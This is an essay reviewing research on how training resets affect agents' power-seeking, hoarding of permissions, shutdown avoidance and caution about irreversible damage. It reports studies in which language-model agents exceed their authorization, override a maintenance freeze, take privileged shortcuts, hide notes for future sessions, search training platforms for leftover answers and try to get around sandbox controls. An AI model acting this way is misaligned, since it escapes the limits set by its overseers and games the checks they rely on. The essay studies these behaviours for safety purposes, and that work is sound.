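Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, add training to the argument by assuming that the agent learns a goal and that every goal consistent with its behavior in training is equally likely. Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always at the end of the level during training. An agent that collects the coin might have learned to pursue it or to reach the end of the level.

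The agent then enters a new situation, from which it can't reach any state it saw in training, and either shuts down or carries on. The rewards that a goal assigns to these new states had no effect on the agent's behavior in training, so swapping them produces another goal that fits the training record. If a goal favors shutdown, swapping the reward for shutting down with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to produces a goal that favors carrying on, because the agent can now collect the larger reward many times instead of once. If there are n such states, every goal that favors shutdown has n counterparts that favor avoiding it. At least n/(n+1) of the goals therefore favor avoiding shutdown, which is 90% when n is nine.

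The proof requires a high discount factor because the discounted number of visits to the other state must exceed 1. If that state is d steps away and the agent can stay there once it arrives, this number is γ^(d−1)/(1−γ). It exceeds 1 for states up to 459 steps away at γ = 0.99, but only up to 22 steps away at γ = 0.9. Shortening the horizon therefore reduces the share of goals for which the theorem can guarantee that the agent avoids shutdown.

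Some of these assumptions fit language-model agents badly. A user's laptop has much in common with a training sandbox, so deployment is not completely different from what the agent saw before. The agent's goals are also unlikely to be a random draw, since it learned from a great deal of human writing before this training began. The theorem is also about an agent's shutdown and does not include a reset. If the learned goal covers only the current task, like the ten-minute version of Carlsmith's coin goal, states visited after the task ends do not count toward it.

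*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a different reason why training might strengthen such goals. It argues that a capable agent with misaligned goals would behave well as long as it expected misbehavior to be penalized, so it would score highly and training would reinforce those goals. This argument doesn't depend on resets either, so evidence of power-seeking alone wouldn't support the claim about episodes.

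### Gathering early and spending before the end

In short episodes, whether an agent should keep gathering resources and access depends on how much time is left. In the invented example, asking for permissions with n steps left gains 0.03n − 1 points, which is positive only when at least 34 steps remain. An agent that knows the time left should therefore ask early or not at all. Pardo and colleagues found a simple version of this behavior in a grid world where every move loses a point. The agent that was given the remaining time learned to stay still when it had too little time to reach either goal.

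Water planners have long dealt with the other half of the problem, what happens to stored resources when a plan ends. Suppose a computer model schedules releases from a reservoir over twelve months and counts only the benefits within those months. It assigns no value to water left at the end, so it releases all the water that has any use before then. The standard remedy is to add a value for water still stored at the end, so that the model holds water back whenever it is worth more next year than now.

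In *Estimating the Economic Value of Interannual Reservoir Storage in Water Resource Systems*, Khadem, Rougé and colleagues (2018) applied this to a 30-reservoir model based on California's Central Valley. They split 72 years into one-year problems, each starting with the water left from the year before, and searched for the end-of-year values that gave the best results over the whole period. Average yearly shortages were 80% lower in volume and 98% lower in cost than under an approximation of historical operation. The historical approach was more cautious, so keeping too much water in reserve can also be expensive.

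Operators who trade battery storage on the electricity market face the same problem. *Optimal Hour-Ahead Bidding in the Real-Time Electricity Market with Battery Storage* (2014) describes a simple method, close to bootstrapping, for valuing the energy left at the end. The operator first solves the problem with leftover energy worth nothing, which gives a value for energy stored at the start. The operator then solves it again, using that value for the energy left at the end. In an informal trial, the new plan no longer forced the battery to empty.

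The end of a plan need not affect its beginning. Prat, Lusby and colleagues (2024), in *How long is long enough?*, offer a test for batteries when prices within the planning period are known. They solve the problem twice, once with the battery as empty as possible at the end and once with it as full as possible. If the operator has to commit now only to the next 24 hours, and both solutions leave the same charge after those hours, no price beyond the end of the plan can change the best decisions for that first day. For agents, this suggests that the early part of a long episode may look the same whether or not a reset is coming. An observer looking for the reset's effect should watch the last part, where the agent would run its reserves down.

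Economists describe a similar path in turnpike theory, where the best long-term plan builds up capital quickly, keeps it near a high level for most of the period and lets it fall only near the end. Money, computing time and disk space can follow this path because an agent uses them up. Permissions don't, because using a password doesn't consume it, and handing it back takes a step that earns no reward. If each step subtracts a point from the reward, the best policy is to keep every permission until the end and to leave background processes running and temporary files in place.

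A spare permission does no harm in training because the reset removes it moments later, but on a company's server it stays until somebody notices it. Designers could penalize the agent for whatever it still holds when the episode ends. In the invented example, any penalty above 1 point makes it worth using a step to give the permissions back. Asking would still gain 3 − 1 − 1 = +1, so the agent would keep asking for permissions it might not need, but would return them afterwards.

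### When turns are the scarce resource

So far, the agent has lost a point at each step. Many language-model agents instead receive a single score at the end, so finishing sooner doesn't raise the score unless the number of turns is limited. Suppose a task takes anywhere from 10 to 60 turns, with every length equally likely, and the limit is 50. The agent finishes in time on 80% of attempts. If a shortcut saves 2 turns, it finishes on 84%. With a limit of 100 turns, the same shortcut makes no difference, because the agent always finishes anyway.

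A length penalty has a steadier effect. If training subtracts 0.01 for every turn, saving 2 turns is worth 0.02 whether or not the agent is close to the limit. Both the limit and the penalty give value to anything that saves time, such as an extra processor, a stored password or permission to skip an approval. They also make it worth deleting an obstacle instead of working around it. But asking for a permission in case it proves useful takes a turn too, so a very tight limit can discourage hoarding while still encouraging deletion.

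There is some direct evidence that training changes how agents use outside resources. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models inside sandboxes with a maximum number of turns and a reward that depended on whether the final output was correct. The models' instructions described the sandbox as a safe, isolated space where they could explore freely. That was true in training, but exploring freely would be unwise on somebody's laptop. The researchers then counted how often each model fetched something from a network or installed a software package.

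The smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, reached for outside resources in 0.8% of its turns before training and 4.1% afterwards. These percentages overstate the increase because its average number of turns per task fell from 23.7 to 7.0. The number of such actions per task rose by roughly half, from about 0.19 to about 0.29. The larger model, Qwen3-Coder, stayed at 5.7% of turns. Training can therefore teach a weak agent to reach for outside resources that help with its task. The counts don't distinguish a package that the agent needed at once from one that it collected in case it proved useful, and only the second would be hoarding.

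### How often finished agents take more than they need

If training had produced a strong habit of hoarding, it should appear where something gathered early can help later. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) created such a setting. An agent acted as the administrator of a Linux system and worked through ten tasks in one container, with up to 25 turns for each. It could see the names of the upcoming tasks from the start, and the container did not reset between them, so extra permissions gained during one task could save time in a later one.

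The agents seldom took that opportunity. Across seven models and 2,800 tasks, a language model judge flagged 51 cases of power-seeking (1.82%), and human reviewers agreed with 40 of them. The judge's average score was 0.87% for acquiring resources and 0.27% for increasing the agent's own autonomy, which included unnecessarily escalating its permissions. These figures may understate how much access the agents gathered, because Azarm and colleagues told the judge not to flag unneeded administrator commands if they were standard practice. The agents also had little to gain from extra permissions, since they already had wide control of the container.

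Power-seeking was more common in longer attempts, with a rate of 8.7% when an agent used 16 to 20 turns on a task and 1.0% when it used five or fewer. This looks like the predicted pattern, in which hoarding brings more reward in long episodes, but every attempt had the same turn limit. The agents that took longest were often struggling, and a longer attempt also has more turns for something to go wrong. One model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes started on later tasks without instructions, which Azarm and colleagues attributed more to confusion than to strategy.

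Agents took resources more often when they couldn't finish a task without them. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven office-like tasks, each with an approved route and a shortcut. In one task, the agent could cover a budget shortfall by moving cloud credits from another team. In another, it could submit a job to a graphics-processor cluster through an account with higher privileges. The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 accounted for none.

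Because the experiment changed one condition at a time, it gives some evidence about motive. When the rules forbade the shortcut, agents took it in 4 of 210 runs if the approved route was open, and in 37 if that route could not succeed. When the rules permitted the shortcut, making it useless for the task reduced its use by 7.6 percentage points. Telling the agent that success was critical made no difference. So the agents responded to whether the resource would help them finish. That fits the incentive in the invented example, but credits that fill a shortfall are not spare. The task closest to hoarding beyond the end of an episode let the agent hide notes for future sessions, and it was one of four tasks that together produced only 13 of the 86 cases.

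The detailed records also contain a counterexample to the prediction that agents give nothing back. In a follow-up, Gemini 3 Flash overrode a maintenance freeze, completed the deployment and then switched the override off. It may have been returning the access it had taken, or making the system look as though nothing had happened. Under the simple calculation, it had no reason to take that extra step in either case.

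Rates are much higher in tests that count any breach of permission. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) built 286 tasks around real incidents and specified what the agent was allowed to do in each. Over 6,864 runs with four models, agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of delegated tasks, at similar rates whether or not the breach caused direct harm. An agent that ignored other people's losses would behave this way, but so would one that failed to notice the limit or the harm. Ordinary task pressures caused more breaches than planted malicious instructions.

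Text-based adventure games offer a rougher measure, with points for progress and a separate score for the power the player uses. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), a plain language-model agent scored the most points of the four versions tested. It also used the most power, but only by a small margin, scoring about 101 compared with 97 to 99 for the other three. Instructing the agent to behave well reduced ethical violations and kept its points total similar, so it had not needed all of its bad behavior to score.

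None of these studies compares agents trained on episodes of different lengths. Azarm and colleagues kept the limit at 25 turns per task, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues kept theirs at 160 messages per run. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* varied the model, the amount of reasoning and the software connecting the model to its tools. Researchers could test the effect of episode length directly by training copies of one model on the same tasks, with the same penalty per turn but limits of 20, 100 and 400 turns. They could then count how often each copy asks for permissions it doesn't yet need, and how often it deletes files that only their owner would miss. If the arithmetic in the invented example is right, requests should become more common as the limit rises, while deletions should stay about the same.

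## Training with rare resets or none

Robotics researchers have already varied the time between resets, in work they call reset-free or autonomous reinforcement learning. In simulation they can make resets rare, remove them or let the agent ask for one. The main purpose of this work is to save labor, so most of the experiments measure how well a robot does its task and give only indirect evidence about whether it becomes more careful.

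### Ordinary algorithms without resets

Ordinary algorithms get worse at the task when resets become rare. For their benchmark of autonomous learning, Sharma and colleagues trained soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm, on a simulated cheetah and a simulated fish. They varied the interval between resets from 1,000 to 200,000 steps, and each test lasted 1,000 steps. Performance dropped sharply for both animals as the interval grew.

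The cheetah only has to run across an endless plane, so in theory the interval between resets shouldn't matter. Sharma and colleagues attribute its trouble with rare resets to the way the algorithm estimates values. Each estimate builds on the estimate for the next step, and a chain of 100,000 such estimates is unstable. When they cut the chain every 1,000 steps, by counting all later reward as zero, the cheetah learned well again even with rare resets, but the fish still did not. The fish has to reach a target, so it must swim away before it can practice again.

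The remedy for the cheetah shortens the credit horizon, so an action's distant consequences count for less in training. Designers who give up resets may therefore also weaken the agent's learned aversion to lasting damage in order to keep training stable.

Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) found a similar decline in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*. They trained four algorithms on five simulated robots without any resets, then repeated the training with a small chance of a reset at every step. The occasional resets raised SAC's final reward, measured as its gain over a random policy, by 1,384% on a swimming robot and 201% on a humanoid learning to stand up. The resets made almost no difference to a robot arm pushing an object.

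In one run without resets, the humanoid stayed in a low, unrewarding posture for a long time, although it was physically able to get out. The swimmer's problem was that one of its angles kept winding further in the same direction, so the algorithm kept receiving values it had not received before. When Wan and colleagues expressed the angle as a value within a single turn, SAC's performance without resets improved about elevenfold.

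In all five environments, the robot could get from almost any state to any other, so the agents got stuck even though nothing they did was irreversible. Hopper, the one-legged robot from the time-limit experiments, doesn't meet this condition because it can't stand up after a fall, and Wan and colleagues left it out of the tests without resets.

Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026), in *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, tested whether the reset interval changes the policy an agent learns or only how fast it learns. They used a grid with a cliff between the start and the goal. Wind occasionally pushes the agent downward, and a fall brings a large penalty and sends the agent back to the start. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, moderately frequent resets sped up learning, but the agent settled on the same policy with or without them.

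Raising γ changed the best route from a long detour away from the cliff to a short, risky path. The penalty for falling is immediate and the reward at the goal is distant, so an agent with a high γ has more to gain from taking the risk. A longer credit horizon makes an agent more careful only about delayed harm.

The resets didn't change the final policy because the algorithm skipped them in its updates. It valued every other step as if the attempt would continue, which amounts to bootstrapping, so the result agrees with the earlier arithmetic on time limits. But a fall from this cliff isn't permanent and its main penalty comes immediately, so the experiment can't show how resets affect what an agent learns about damage with delayed penalties.

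### Why a trapped agent learns so little

In an environment with a real trap, rarer resets make each fall worse for the learner, because it stays in the trap longer, but they also give it fewer falls to learn from. Suppose an untrained agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling into a trap at every step and can't get out without a reset. The table shows what a million steps of training would contain if the agent's behavior never improved.

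| Steps between resets | Falls into the trap | Share of training spent trapped |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | about 907 | 9% |
| 2,000 | about 432 | 57% |
| 200,000 | 5 | 99.5% |
| No resets | 1 | 99.9% |

An agent that is reset every 200 steps gets hundreds of examples of the wrong move and plenty of time outside the trap to practice avoiding it. Without resets, it makes the mistake once, and almost everything it learns afterwards is about states inside the trap. *Leave no Trace* likewise acknowledges that an agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or a similar one, and gone through a manual reset.

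Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, reduce the difficulty to a problem they call Heaven or Hell. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell in advance which is which. Without resets, no algorithm can guarantee a good result, because the agent can only find out which action is bad by taking one, and that choice is permanent. If the agent instead has 100 episodes with a reset after each, it gets low reward in at most one.

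Resets lower the learned cost of a trap, but they also give an agent experience from which it can learn that the trap exists, so removing them doesn't teach caution by itself.

### A second policy that undoes the first

*Leave no Trace* dealt with this in 2017 by pairing the policy that does the task, called the forward policy, with a reset policy that earns reward for bringing the robot back. They work as follows:

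1. The forward policy proposes an action.
2. The reset policy's value function estimates how well the robot could return to its starting state after that action.
3. If the estimate is above a threshold, the robot takes the action. If it is below, the robot doesn't take it, and the reset policy takes control. This is an early abort.
4. When the forward policy's turn ends, the reset policy tries to bring the robot back for another attempt.
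5. If the reset policy fails a set number of times in a row, a person resets the environment by hand.

If the reset policy earns 1 for a successful return and 0 otherwise, the estimate in step 2 is the probability of getting back. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced manual resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps the agent needed to solve the task.

The method also worked on larger simulated robots. A robot pushing a puck that could slide out of its workspace eventually matched the reward of ordinary episodic training with half as many manual resets. A cheetah running along a cliff needed about a tenth as many manual resets as ordinary training and earned substantially more reward. Allowing more return attempts before calling for a person reduced manual resets further. On the puck task, allowing one attempt led to 64% fewer manual resets than ordinary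 training. Allowing four cut the remaining number by a factor of 2.5 but lowered the reward by somewhat less than 25%.

These totals overstate how much caution the robots learned. Ordinary training uses a manual reset after every episode, so part of the reduction comes from robots walking back to the start by themselves. Comparing runs that differ only in the abort threshold gives a better measure. On the puck task, a stricter threshold reduced manual resets by 33% with almost no loss of reward.

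In another experiment, the agent could finish a grid world at either of two goals, one of which it could never leave. The forward policy had no preference between the goals, and the early aborts kept the agent away from the one it could not leave. A developer who deployed the forward policy alone might therefore lose much of the protection.

When the researchers removed both the reset policy and the manual resets, the agent failed even at a fully reversible task, catching a ball in a cup. Once the ball was in, keeping it there earned the maximum reward, so the agent stopped practicing and never learned to catch the ball from below.

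The protection also covers only what the reset policy's reward measures. The cheetah's reset reward measured its distance from the start, whether it was standing and how much effort it used. Knocking over a lamp on the way would not have changed its estimated chance of a good return. *Leave no Trace* also counts every manual reset as equally bad, although the paper notes that breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach.

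### Two ways to keep score

Whether training penalizes early damage depends partly on how researchers measure success. Sharma and colleagues use two scores. In the deployment setting, they regularly test the current policy from a fresh starting state and add up how far it falls short of the best possible policy:

shortfall = sum over training of (best return − current policy's return from a fresh start)

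In the continuing setting there is no separate test, and the score is the average reward during the agent's whole life:

lifetime score = total reward so far / number of steps so far

An agent's final test score and lifetime average can give opposite impressions of it. In a task where a robot arm has to close a door, with resets at least 100,000 steps apart, an ordinary algorithm scored 0.00 out of 1 on the final test, while a method with a forward and a reset policy scored 1.00. But their lifetime averages were similar, at 0.37 for the ordinary algorithm and 0.33 for the other method. The ordinary algorithm could collect reward by leaving the door closed, while the other method kept opening the door to practice closing it.

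The deployment score excludes any damage the robot does during training, because every test starts in a repaired environment. The lifetime score includes that damage only if it lowers later reward.

Some agents trained with rare resets got better at recovering from unusual situations, because they had to deal with the results of their own actions. Sharma and colleagues tested policies on a tabletop task from starting positions spread over the whole table. A policy trained with frequent resets lost 37.4% of its performance, while two trained with rare resets lost 2% and 14.3%. Better recovery reduces the number of states an agent can't escape, but avoiding those states is a different skill.

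### Learning when to ask for help

Sharma and colleagues' benchmark mostly concerns tasks the robot can undo. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, added objects the robot could lose permanently, such as a mug it can drop out of reach. Their method, PAINT (proactive agent interventions), trains a classifier to recognize irreversible states and asks a person for a reset when the agent seems to be in one.

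A person has to label the classifier's training examples. Every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible until the next reset, so the person's answers only need to locate the change from reversible to irreversible. To keep the number of questions small, Xie and colleagues use a binary search. The person labels the middle state of the record, which settles the labels for one half, and the search continues in the other half. This takes about 17 questions for a record of 100,000 steps. In a maze task, an average of 3,260 answers were enough to label 200,000 states.

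The algorithm then replaces the normal reward in every irreversible state with a value slightly below the lowest normal reward, R_min. It treats this penalty as lasting forever, so the value of a move into such a state is

(R_min − ε) / (1 − γ)

where ε sets the size of the extra penalty. With R_min at 0, ε at 1 and γ at 0.99, the value is −100, the same as for the trap in the Last Moment problem. The agent doesn't have to spend a single extra step in the trap to learn this, and the full penalty applies even if a person is about to reset the environment.

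The maze reset every 500 steps. Two harder tasks reset every 100,000 steps (inserting a peg) and every 200,000 steps (moving a mug), but the agent could ask for a reset sooner. It needed 124 resets for the peg and 80 for the mug, roughly one every 25,000 steps, and its requests became rarer as training went on. A competing method with no rule for requesting help used only 10 resets but made no meaningful progress.

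Experience of the traps also helped here. In the maze, once the classifier judged that the agent was stuck, the agent moved at random for the rest of the episode. This gave the classifier more varied examples of irreversible states, and the agent learned less efficiently without it. By the end of training, the classifier also marked many harmless parts of the maze as irreversible. Xie and colleagues consider this an advantage because the agent didn't need those areas, but it might have hindered an agent with several tasks in the maze.

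Later methods need less human guidance. *When Learning Is Out of Reach, Reset* detects irreversible moves without labels. Its agents learned to find objects in simulated rooms with a higher success rate and 99.97% fewer resets than episodic training. Lee (2025), in *Robust and Scalable Autonomous Reinforcement Learning in Irreversible Environments*, trains forward and reset policies on states that are currently neither too easy nor too hard for the agent. The algorithm recognizes irreversible states by the agent's behavior in them rather than their appearance. A robot on its back and a robot wedged in a corner look different, but both may move their legs without getting anywhere. Lee reports better performance than earlier methods with fewer manual resets, in both reversible and irreversible environments. Other work, such as *Learning to Undo* (2025), gives the agent a way to roll back its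 own actions.

### The theory of traps

Most mathematical guarantees for learning by exploration assume that an agent can get from any state to any other. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) informally describes such an environment as one where any mistake can eventually be forgiven. This assumption lets a learning algorithm try everything, but it fails for a robot helicopter, which can't recover from a crash.

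Moldovan and Abbeel define safety as the agent's ability to return to its starting state. A policy is δ-safe if, when somebody recalls the agent at an unpredictable moment, some return policy would bring it back with probability at least δ. Going further may be unsafe even when the agent knows there is a way back, if it can't tell whether that way is up or to the left.

Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel replace δ-safety with a stricter condition that can be checked efficiently. This condition penalizes moves with uncertain results, so the agent may avoid places it could have explored safely.

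In *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes*, Dai (2022) instead defines the problem in terms of reward, calling an environment recoverable if the best long-run average reward is the same from every starting state. Mixing cream into coffee is irreversible, but it is harmless if the mixture is as good as the separate ingredients. Under this definition, deleting a folder is also harmless if no later reward depends on it, even if its owner can never get it back. The deletion would violate Moldovan and Abbeel's condition if the description of the starting state included the folder.

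*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) notes that some earlier results in safe learning assumed periodic resets and a safe policy known in advance. In that paper, Plaut and colleagues avoid both assumptions by letting the agent ask a mentor to demonstrate the right action. They prove that, over time, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while the share of steps on which it asks for help falls toward zero. The proof assumes that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar states.

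The guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. If n numbers describe each state, the bound on the average shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)) over T steps. When n is 10, halving the bound takes about four million times as many steps. The agent's caution also depends on the mentor. If the mentor carelessly deletes other people's files, an agent that does the same can still meet the guarantee.

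### When an agent can pay for a reset

Dai also studies environments where the agent can choose to reset, which returns it to the start and earns no reward for that step. Dai first assumes that the best policy never needs a reset. The Reset-UCRL algorithm then learns which parts of the environment are worth staying in. It explores by favoring actions whose results are uncertain and might turn out well. Dai gives the algorithm the exact effect of a reset, so it has no reason to reset just to learn what a reset does. In a small numerical experiment, it used fewer resets than the alternatives and stopped resetting altogether in the best part of the environment.

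Without that assumption, an agent can earn more by destroying things when resets are quick and carry little penalty. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step by running a machine gently. If it runs the machine hard, it earns 2 points per step for ten steps, then the machine breaks and takes one step to reset. Running the machine hard earns 20 points every 11 steps, or about 1.8 per step, so the agent should break it repeatedly. Gentle use becomes the better policy only if each reset carries a penalty of more than 9 points.

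Wan and colleagues observed similar behavior in their second set of experiments. They removed the time limit from tasks in which walking and running robots reset whenever they fell or flipped over. The algorithm treated a reset as an ordinary step with a 10-point penalty, leading to a fresh starting state from which the robot could earn more reward. The resulting policies earned more in this setting than policies from episodic training, and did so by resetting more often.

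A robot might learn to fall more often if falling no longer ends the episode. Suppose it earns 3 points per step and the discount factor γ is 0.99, so its future reward is worth about 300 points. The robot loses all of that if a fall terminates the episode. If it instead receives a 10-point penalty and is put back on its feet, it loses only those 10 points and whatever reward it misses while getting back up to speed. The algorithm assigns credit across the reset, so it credits the fall with reward earned after the environment has been repaired.

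Increasing the penalty for a reset made the robots reset less often and, in some cases, raised their total reward. This result is some of the most direct evidence for the mechanism behind the claim, and it shows that the size of the penalty can matter more than how often resets are available.

### Built-in caution and learned caution

The agents in these experiments avoided actions they couldn't undo mostly because the designers rewarded returning to the start or penalized irreversible states or resets. The agents learned how to apply these rules. *Leave no Trace* didn't give its agent a list of dangerous moves, and Lee's method doesn't need task-specific knowledge to recognize a trap.

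Ordinary agents can still learn to avoid a trap that lowers their reward, as the Sokoban players did. The robot experiments provide little evidence that rarer resets strengthen that tendency. Ordinary agents did learn without help to stay where they were already earning reward, with the ball in the cup or the door closed. The agent benefits from such a position immediately and isn't saving it for later, though the behavior can look like resource hoarding.

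The experiments can't show whether rare resets encourage hoarding, because the robots had no money, permissions or spare computing power to collect. An agent that runs for months in one computer system could collect all three.

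## What language-model sandboxes erase and what survives them

Language-model agents usually train in disposable sandboxes. Engineering papers from 2026 show how much resetting a sandbox erases and what it leaves behind.

### From image to disposal

DeepSeek's platform builds each sandbox in layers. The lowest layer holds the operating system, and the ones above it hold the task's code and the agent's tools. These layers are all read-only, so Huang and colleagues put a writable layer on top to store every change the agent makes. If the agent deletes a project file, the top layer marks the file as missing, but the original stays intact in the layer below. To reset the environment, the platform discards the top layer, so nobody has to find out what the agent broke.

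File edits, installed packages and running services persist from one command to the next, so the agent has to deal with its own mistakes until the training program stops the sandbox or its allotted time runs out. In a sample from one week in early 2026, the median container lasted 17.4 minutes and the median microVM, a small virtual machine with stronger isolation, lasted 15.5 minutes. About one in a hundred sandboxes lasted more than three hours. Agents also had little reason to hoard computing power, since about 90% of the sandboxes used no more than 5% of the processor capacity requested for them.

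Several attempts usually start from the same state, so that the algorithm can compare them. In *Belayer*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with eight attempts at each prompt, and the median attempt took 460.8 seconds. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar process for a coding model, with a virtual machine for each environment and a group of attempts at each problem. Cursor never trains on the same prompt twice, so even if a damaged copy of a project survived, no later attempt at that problem would start from it.

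Some sandbox state outlasts the episode that produced it. DeepSeek uses agents to build many of its training environments. An agent sets up a project, the platform takes a snapshot of the disk, and other agents later start from that snapshot. Anything the builder leaves behind, including the answers to the task, could therefore reach many later episodes, so DeepSeek deletes leftover build data before it packs the snapshot. Cursor can copy a running environment, with its files and memory, and can keep the final state of an attempt for later inspection.

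DeepSeek also pauses sandboxes when another job needs the graphics processors that run the model. The agent later continues in the same sandbox, so the pause doesn't end the episode. An earlier version of the system lost track of the agent's progress during these interruptions and had to replay a log of its commands. It reused the recorded results instead of running the commands again, because rerunning some commands would have had a different effect or repeated the original one.

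### Recovery from a crash

The simplest way to recover from a sandbox crash is to restart the attempt from the original image, but this wastes a lot of work. Zhou, Hu and colleagues found that a 1% failure rate among the agent's actions made rollouts take 48.7% longer. Their system, Belayer, instead saves checkpoints between actions, while the model is writing its next response and the sandbox would otherwise be idle.

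A checkpoint contains the writable layer, the running programs and the text in the model's context, all from the same moment. After a crash, Belayer creates a fresh container from the original image, restores the saved files and programs, and returns the model to the matching point in its context, where it starts generating new actions. Belayer deletes the checkpoints when the rollout ends.

This kind of recovery could hide an agent's mistakes from training. Belayer is meant for infrastructure faults, but agents can also crash a sandbox themselves. Huang and colleagues describe an ordinary file search that crashed the kernel, the core of the operating system. If recovery software treated that crash as an infrastructure fault, it would return the agent to a point before the mistake, with no memory of it. The final record of the attempt would also omit the command, so training could not penalize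 it, and the mistake would have no consequences for the agent even within the episode.

Poor recovery can cause the opposite error. In one example, Zhou, Hu and colleagues simulated a memory failure in the infrastructure that reached the model as an ordinary error message. The model treated the failure as a problem with its task and changed its next action, so it never found the real bug. Training would then have counted the infrastructure failure against the model.

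### What a snapshot misses

How much a saved copy can restore depends on how the system makes the copy. The table adapts a comparison from the same paper and adds a column for remote services.

| Method | Model's context | Files | Running programs | Remote services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log of the attempt | Yes | No | No | No |
| Git (version control) | No | Partly | No | No |
| File-system snapshot | No | Yes | No | No |
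| Process checkpoint | No | No | Yes | No |
| Belayer checkpoint | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Git restores committed code, but not installed packages or untracked files. None of the methods can undo a change to a remote service. Belayer relies on the sandbox to prevent such changes, and its guarantee doesn't cover setups where agents can write to remote services or to folders on the host machine.

Few useful sandboxes are completely sealed, since agents need packages, search tools and sometimes the internet. Cursor runs some tools outside the agent's environment and keeps a separate copy of its production backend for training. DeepSeek reuses containers for very short tasks, and Huang and colleagues describe the cleanup between tasks as "best-effort". A change in any of these places might outlast the attempt that made it.

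Agents also look for such traces. Huang and colleagues found agents searching the platform's files and logs for leftover answers, and using package services to find published versions of code they were supposed to write. One attempt to get around the platform's controls corrupted a file system and forced it to shut down. In another case, a command that printed without stopping left tens of gigabytes of output on shared storage.

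The premise that resets erase damage holds for the agent's own files and programs but is weaker for anything that several sandboxes share.

### Inheriting the damage without the bill

Suppose a shared disk survives from one attempt to the next, but each attempt is still scored separately. An agent fills the disk with temporary files, passes its tests and gets a score of 1. The next day's agents run out of space and fail more often. Their failures don't change the first agent's score, because the training algorithm has already finished with that attempt.

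Faced with the full disk, the later agents may still learn to check the free space or delete old files, since either could help them pass. Training therefore teaches them to repair inherited damage when the repair helps them in the current attempt, but it gives them no reason to leave space for the agents that follow.

The incentive is worse when attempts at the same task run at the same time and the algorithm compares their scores. Suppose eight agents attempting the same task share the disk, and one fills it, which lowers the other seven agents' chances of passing by 0.1 each. The group's average score falls by 0.7/8, or 0.0875. This raises the score of the agent that filled the disk by the same amount relative to the average, so training reinforces what it did. A helpful note that raised the other seven agents' chances by 0.1 each would lower its author's relative score by 0.0875. Agents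 working on other tasks aren't in this average, so harming or helping them has no effect on the agent's relative score.

Similarly, a useful file from an earlier attempt raises the score of the agent that finds it, but leaving such a file takes time and earns nothing unless the file helps before the current attempt ends. That can happen if the agent needs its own notes later, or if it posts a request and another agent answers while the first is still running. Answering another agent's request doesn't raise the helper's own score unless the helper gets something in return.

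In a store that persists between attempts, we would therefore expect personal notes and requests to appear first, and agents to learn to search the store more readily than to contribute to it. But the same parameters produce both habits, so a model that learns to treat the store as a shared notebook may start writing in it as well as reading it.

### Incentives that cross the boundary anyway

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether cutting off credit really makes a learner ignore the effects of its actions on later rounds. Carlsmith's example of daily agents, who take 1 point or give 10 to the next day's agent, is a version of their experiment. In the original, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

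| Previous move | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | +1/2 |
| Defected | −1 | −1/2 |

Cooperating is like tidying a workspace for the next attempt. It lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next round's reward by 1, regardless of earlier actions. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, while one that always defects averages −1/2. But Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0, so the algorithm considered only the current reward and should have learned to defect.

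A basic policy-gradient algorithm did so. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. The rewards were the same and each learner still had a γ of 0, but many populations now learned to cooperate, especially large ones with frequent replacement. As with Q-learning in Carlsmith's account, learners that usually cooperated also received the benefits, so they scored well and the process copied them.

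This worked even when replacement followed every round, so the effect doesn't require selection based on a long stretch of time. When Krueger and colleagues instead used an outer algorithm that maximized total reward over the last T rounds, cooperation appeared only if T was greater than 1.

They call an incentive present if the behavior would improve performance, and revealed if the learner would pick up the behavior with enough training. The incentive to cooperate was present throughout but hidden from the basic algorithm, and population-based training revealed it.

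Carlsmith calls the unit that designers treat as an episode the "intuitive episode" and the span over which training applies pressure the "incentivized episode". In the experiment, the incentivized episode was one round judging by γ, but selection between learners lengthened it. Developers of language models also select, for instance when they compare several versions of a model and continue with the best. If each version trained in its own lasting workspace, this selection could favor one that kept its workspace in order, but it could equally favor one that had stockpiled permissions.

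We still can't infer a model's goals from a longer incentivized episode. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith warns against assuming too quickly that a model trained to maximize reward in an episode will have the goal of getting reward for all time.

Krueger and colleagues also tried to hide the incentive again with context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another learner gets the results of its actions. In the prisoner's dilemma this brought cooperation close to its original level, though with ten learners and very frequent replacement, cooperation still reached 20% in some cases. Context swapping didn't work well in a simulated news service, where population-based training made the recommendations more accurate but also changed the users' interests faster.

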